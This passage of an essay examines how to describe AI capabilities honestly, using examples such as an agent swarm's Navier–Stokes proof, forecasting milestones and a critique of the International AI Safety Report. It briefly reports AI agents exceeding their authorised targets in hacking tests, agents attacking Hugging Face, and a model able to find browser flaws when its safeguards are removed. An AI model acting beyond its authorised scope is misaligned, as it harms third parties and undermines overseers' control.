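| An unreleased model, "significantly more capable" than Astra | Ran the agents that found the proof |
| A group of about 10,000 agents | Found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started |
| OpenAI's staff | Chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups, moved agents between problems and passed useful findings along |

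A public model's results show what customers can do now, and what attackers can do if they get around its safeguards. An unreleased model's results show what its developer can do now, and what customers might be able to do some months later. Someone with a ChatGPT subscription might therefore have been unable to find the Navier–Stokes proof, but it would have been wrong to conclude from public models alone in early September that AI could not do such work.

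A team's result shows what many agents can do with a large computing budget, so it can't be used to describe what one agent can do. The 10,000 agents that worked on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens of output. The internal model has no public price, but at Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that output would have cost about $6.5 million.

OpenAI's staff helped decide where to look. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the earlier solution to build on. They also gathered the best ideas from the separate groups and shared them. The proof is still impressive, but it would be wrong to say that AI solved the problem on its own, and the proof isn't evidence that models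 can now run a research project by themselves.

Even "an unreleased model" is slightly simplified, because OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Quanta Magazine fit nearly everything that matters into one sentence, reporting that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found the result with a model that the public couldn't use.

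### Three loose sentences, rewritten

People often say of the strongest models that "it is nowhere near superintelligence". The sentence has no named system and no standard, and "near" could refer to ability or to time. A better version is:

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met an average of 65% of Epoch AI's requirements on 11 office tasks, with one attempt each and no human help. Epoch would not have accepted any of the results from an employee. Superintelligence requires outperforming experts at virtually everything, so these models are not superintelligent. The results don't show how long they will fall short.

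"It is basically AGI" has the opposite purpose but the same faults. The AGI Society complained that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman gave a definition or a test when they made such claims in September. "Basically" also conceals whichever parts are missing. The sentence could become:

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person who finished them, when its software kept its reasoning between moves. It may qualify as AGI if AGI means performing at the level of a median adult, but no published results compare it with a representative sample of adults across the main mental abilities. The model does not meet the standard of a competent professional in office work.

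"It is only a tool" is a claim about control that people often use as if it were a claim about ability. Many customers do use Astra as a tool. But a model that chooses its own steps can choose ones that nobody authorised, and OpenAI now measures how often this happens:

People decide what GPT-6 Astra works on and what it can access, but it chooses most of the steps itself. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Agents have also gone beyond their instructions outside tests. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

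A simple tool such as a hammer doesn't need a test like this. The word "only" leaves out both the bad news and the good news of the improvement from 48% to zero.

### One model described for two readers

A policymaker and a forecaster need different selections from the same evidence. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but more of its results are public than those of its successor. A paragraph for a policymaker might read:

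> GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. With software that gives it tools and memory, it solves nearly all the problems in the hardest part of a research mathematics benchmark, and about half of well-defined software tasks that take a professional a working week. It cannot yet replace a capable office worker. In an October trial on 11 tasks at a research organisation, all of its work needed revision or was unusable, and some of its errors were hard to spot. It is already dangerous in cybersecurity, where OpenAI places it in its highest risk category because without safeguards it can find unknown flaws in well-defended browsers and turn them into working attacks. The public version refuses such requests, so safety depends on those safeguards working. The tests did not cover months of continuous work in one job. OpenAI has built stronger models,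 so this description needs revising with each major release.

The forecaster needs fewer consequences and more about units, trends and gaps in the data:

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index as calculated that November. On METR's checkable software tasks, it has a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, though the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates. In October, it met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for office work. The best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and METR's horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. No comparable trend exists for judgement on open-ended work, where the model is weakest. No score on the index corresponds to superintelligence, so these figures do not imply a date for it.

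The policymaker's paragraph omits index scores because no decision about hacking safeguards depends on them. The forecaster's paragraph omits the browser attacks, but would need them if the forecast were about cybercrime. Both paragraphs include the failed office work, which would be the easiest thing to leave out of a summary of Astra's achievements.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecaster should name milestones that somebody can check. The AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder depends on whether a company would rather fire its human engineers than stop using AI. The idea is easy to understand, but no company is likely to face that choice, so whoever scored the forecast would have to guess what the company would do. A forecaster could instead predict that by the end of 2027, Epoch AI will accept a public model's work without revision on at least nine of Epoch's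 11 October tasks, with one attempt per task and no human help. The task list would have to stay fixed, because Epoch drops tasks once models can do them.

Even a numerical milestone is ambiguous unless it specifies the test setup. Suppose someone had predicted in July that a model would pass 70% on ARC-AGI-3 by the day of Astra's launch. Scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were both published that day, so the forecaster and a sceptic could each have claimed to be right.

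It also helps to give distance and speed separately, because forecasters can agree on a date while disagreeing about both. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect some milestone in three years. Ana thinks models need two more doublings of their time horizon, at 18 months each. Ben thinks they need 12 more, at three months each. If the milestone turns out to need two more doublings than each assumed, Ana's date moves back by three years and Ben's by only six months.

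Finally, forecasters should write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 might commit to moving the date at least two years later if models still fail most of Epoch's tasks at the end of 2027. Someone who thinks it is decades away might commit to a much earlier date if a model learns a new job's unwritten skills over a few weeks, as a person does. Otherwise, they could easily decide afterwards that the failed tasks were unfair or that the job never needed much skill.

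ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve. It plainly acknowledges that Astra's results contradicted this, and the admission is useful because the expectation was specific enough to be proved wrong.

### What the International AI Safety Report does

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report already follows much of this advice. Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged" and say that this variation makes them hard to assess with a single metric. In the body of the report, they give task lengths with success rates and warn of an "evaluation gap" between results in controlled tests and performance in real use. Each chapter on capabilities also has a part on missing evidence, which is a good way to make sure that gaps in testing are recorded.

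Its summary table is much weaker. It lists what "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can and cannot do, with no model, setup or success rate. It lists solving mathematics problems that need new insight as something AI cannot do, which was plainly false within ten months. It also lists carrying out projects lasting several days without help, which models now do about half the time on METR's well-defined software tasks. Other entries have held up better, such as AI's inability to write with very high reliability and no false statements.

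Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to show with high confidence that an AI system can't do something, because results depend so much on the examples and prompts. This applies to their own table. If the entry had been "No public model that researchers had tested by December 2025 could do this reliably," it would have stayed true, and a minister reading it in November 2026 would have known to look for newer results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs are snapshots of a fast-moving field, but people copy tables without the surrounding text.

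The forecasts in the report show why it is worth making a claim specific enough to be wrong. In one study the report cites, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The experts were badly wrong, but readers can measure the error because the forecast included a score and a date.

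The report also contains four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They are good capability profiles because they describe memory, learning on the job, social tasks and physical work separately. But the report calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities, and almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit one of them. The scenarios can therefore help a government prepare for several outcomes, but readers can't use them to judge whether the report's authors understood where AI was heading.

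### Are profiles too long, too hard to rank and too cautious?

Hardly anyone needs all 30 results in a profile, and busy people won't read seven details for each. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient notes needs a few results on medical text, its own language and the rate of false statements. The rest can go in an appendix. Short versions will spread whatever the author does, as the 99.9% did, so it is better for the author to write one. "62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features" would have fitted in the first paragraph of most news stories.

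Models can sometimes be ranked without a single overall score, despite the objection that ranking requires one. If one model does at least as well as another on every test, it ranks at least as high however the tests are weighted. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for which both have a score. But OpenAI chose the tests, and TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol on some others, including one based on economically valuable tasks.

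Astra and Fable 5.1 can't be ranked in this way even within OpenAI's table. Astra leads by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, while Fable leads by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. A buyer choosing between them has to weigh one result against the other, and may well end up with a single number. That number can record the buyer's priorities, but it is misleading when someone else uses it as a measure of intelligence or of the distance to superintelligence, because a different averaging method can change the result completely.

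The most worrying objection is that careful wording can hide hype or cause for alarm. OpenAI's footnote on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of hidden hype. It reasonably says that the changed settings "better match real-world performance", but the table above it still compares Astra with models that ran without them. Similarly, a sentence with four qualifications about a model's "cyber capabilities" may hide cause for alarm by omitting that the model can break into well-defended systems.

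A writer can follow every rule above and still bury the main point, and more careful wording won't fix that. The description should begin with the consequence in ordinary words and put any qualification that would change the reader's decision right beside it, which in a table means in the same cell or the next column. Writers should apply the same standard to results they like and results they don't. Demanding the harness, the budget and the number of attempts for every impressive score, but accepting a single failed attempt as proof of a model's limits, is biased even if it looks rigorous.
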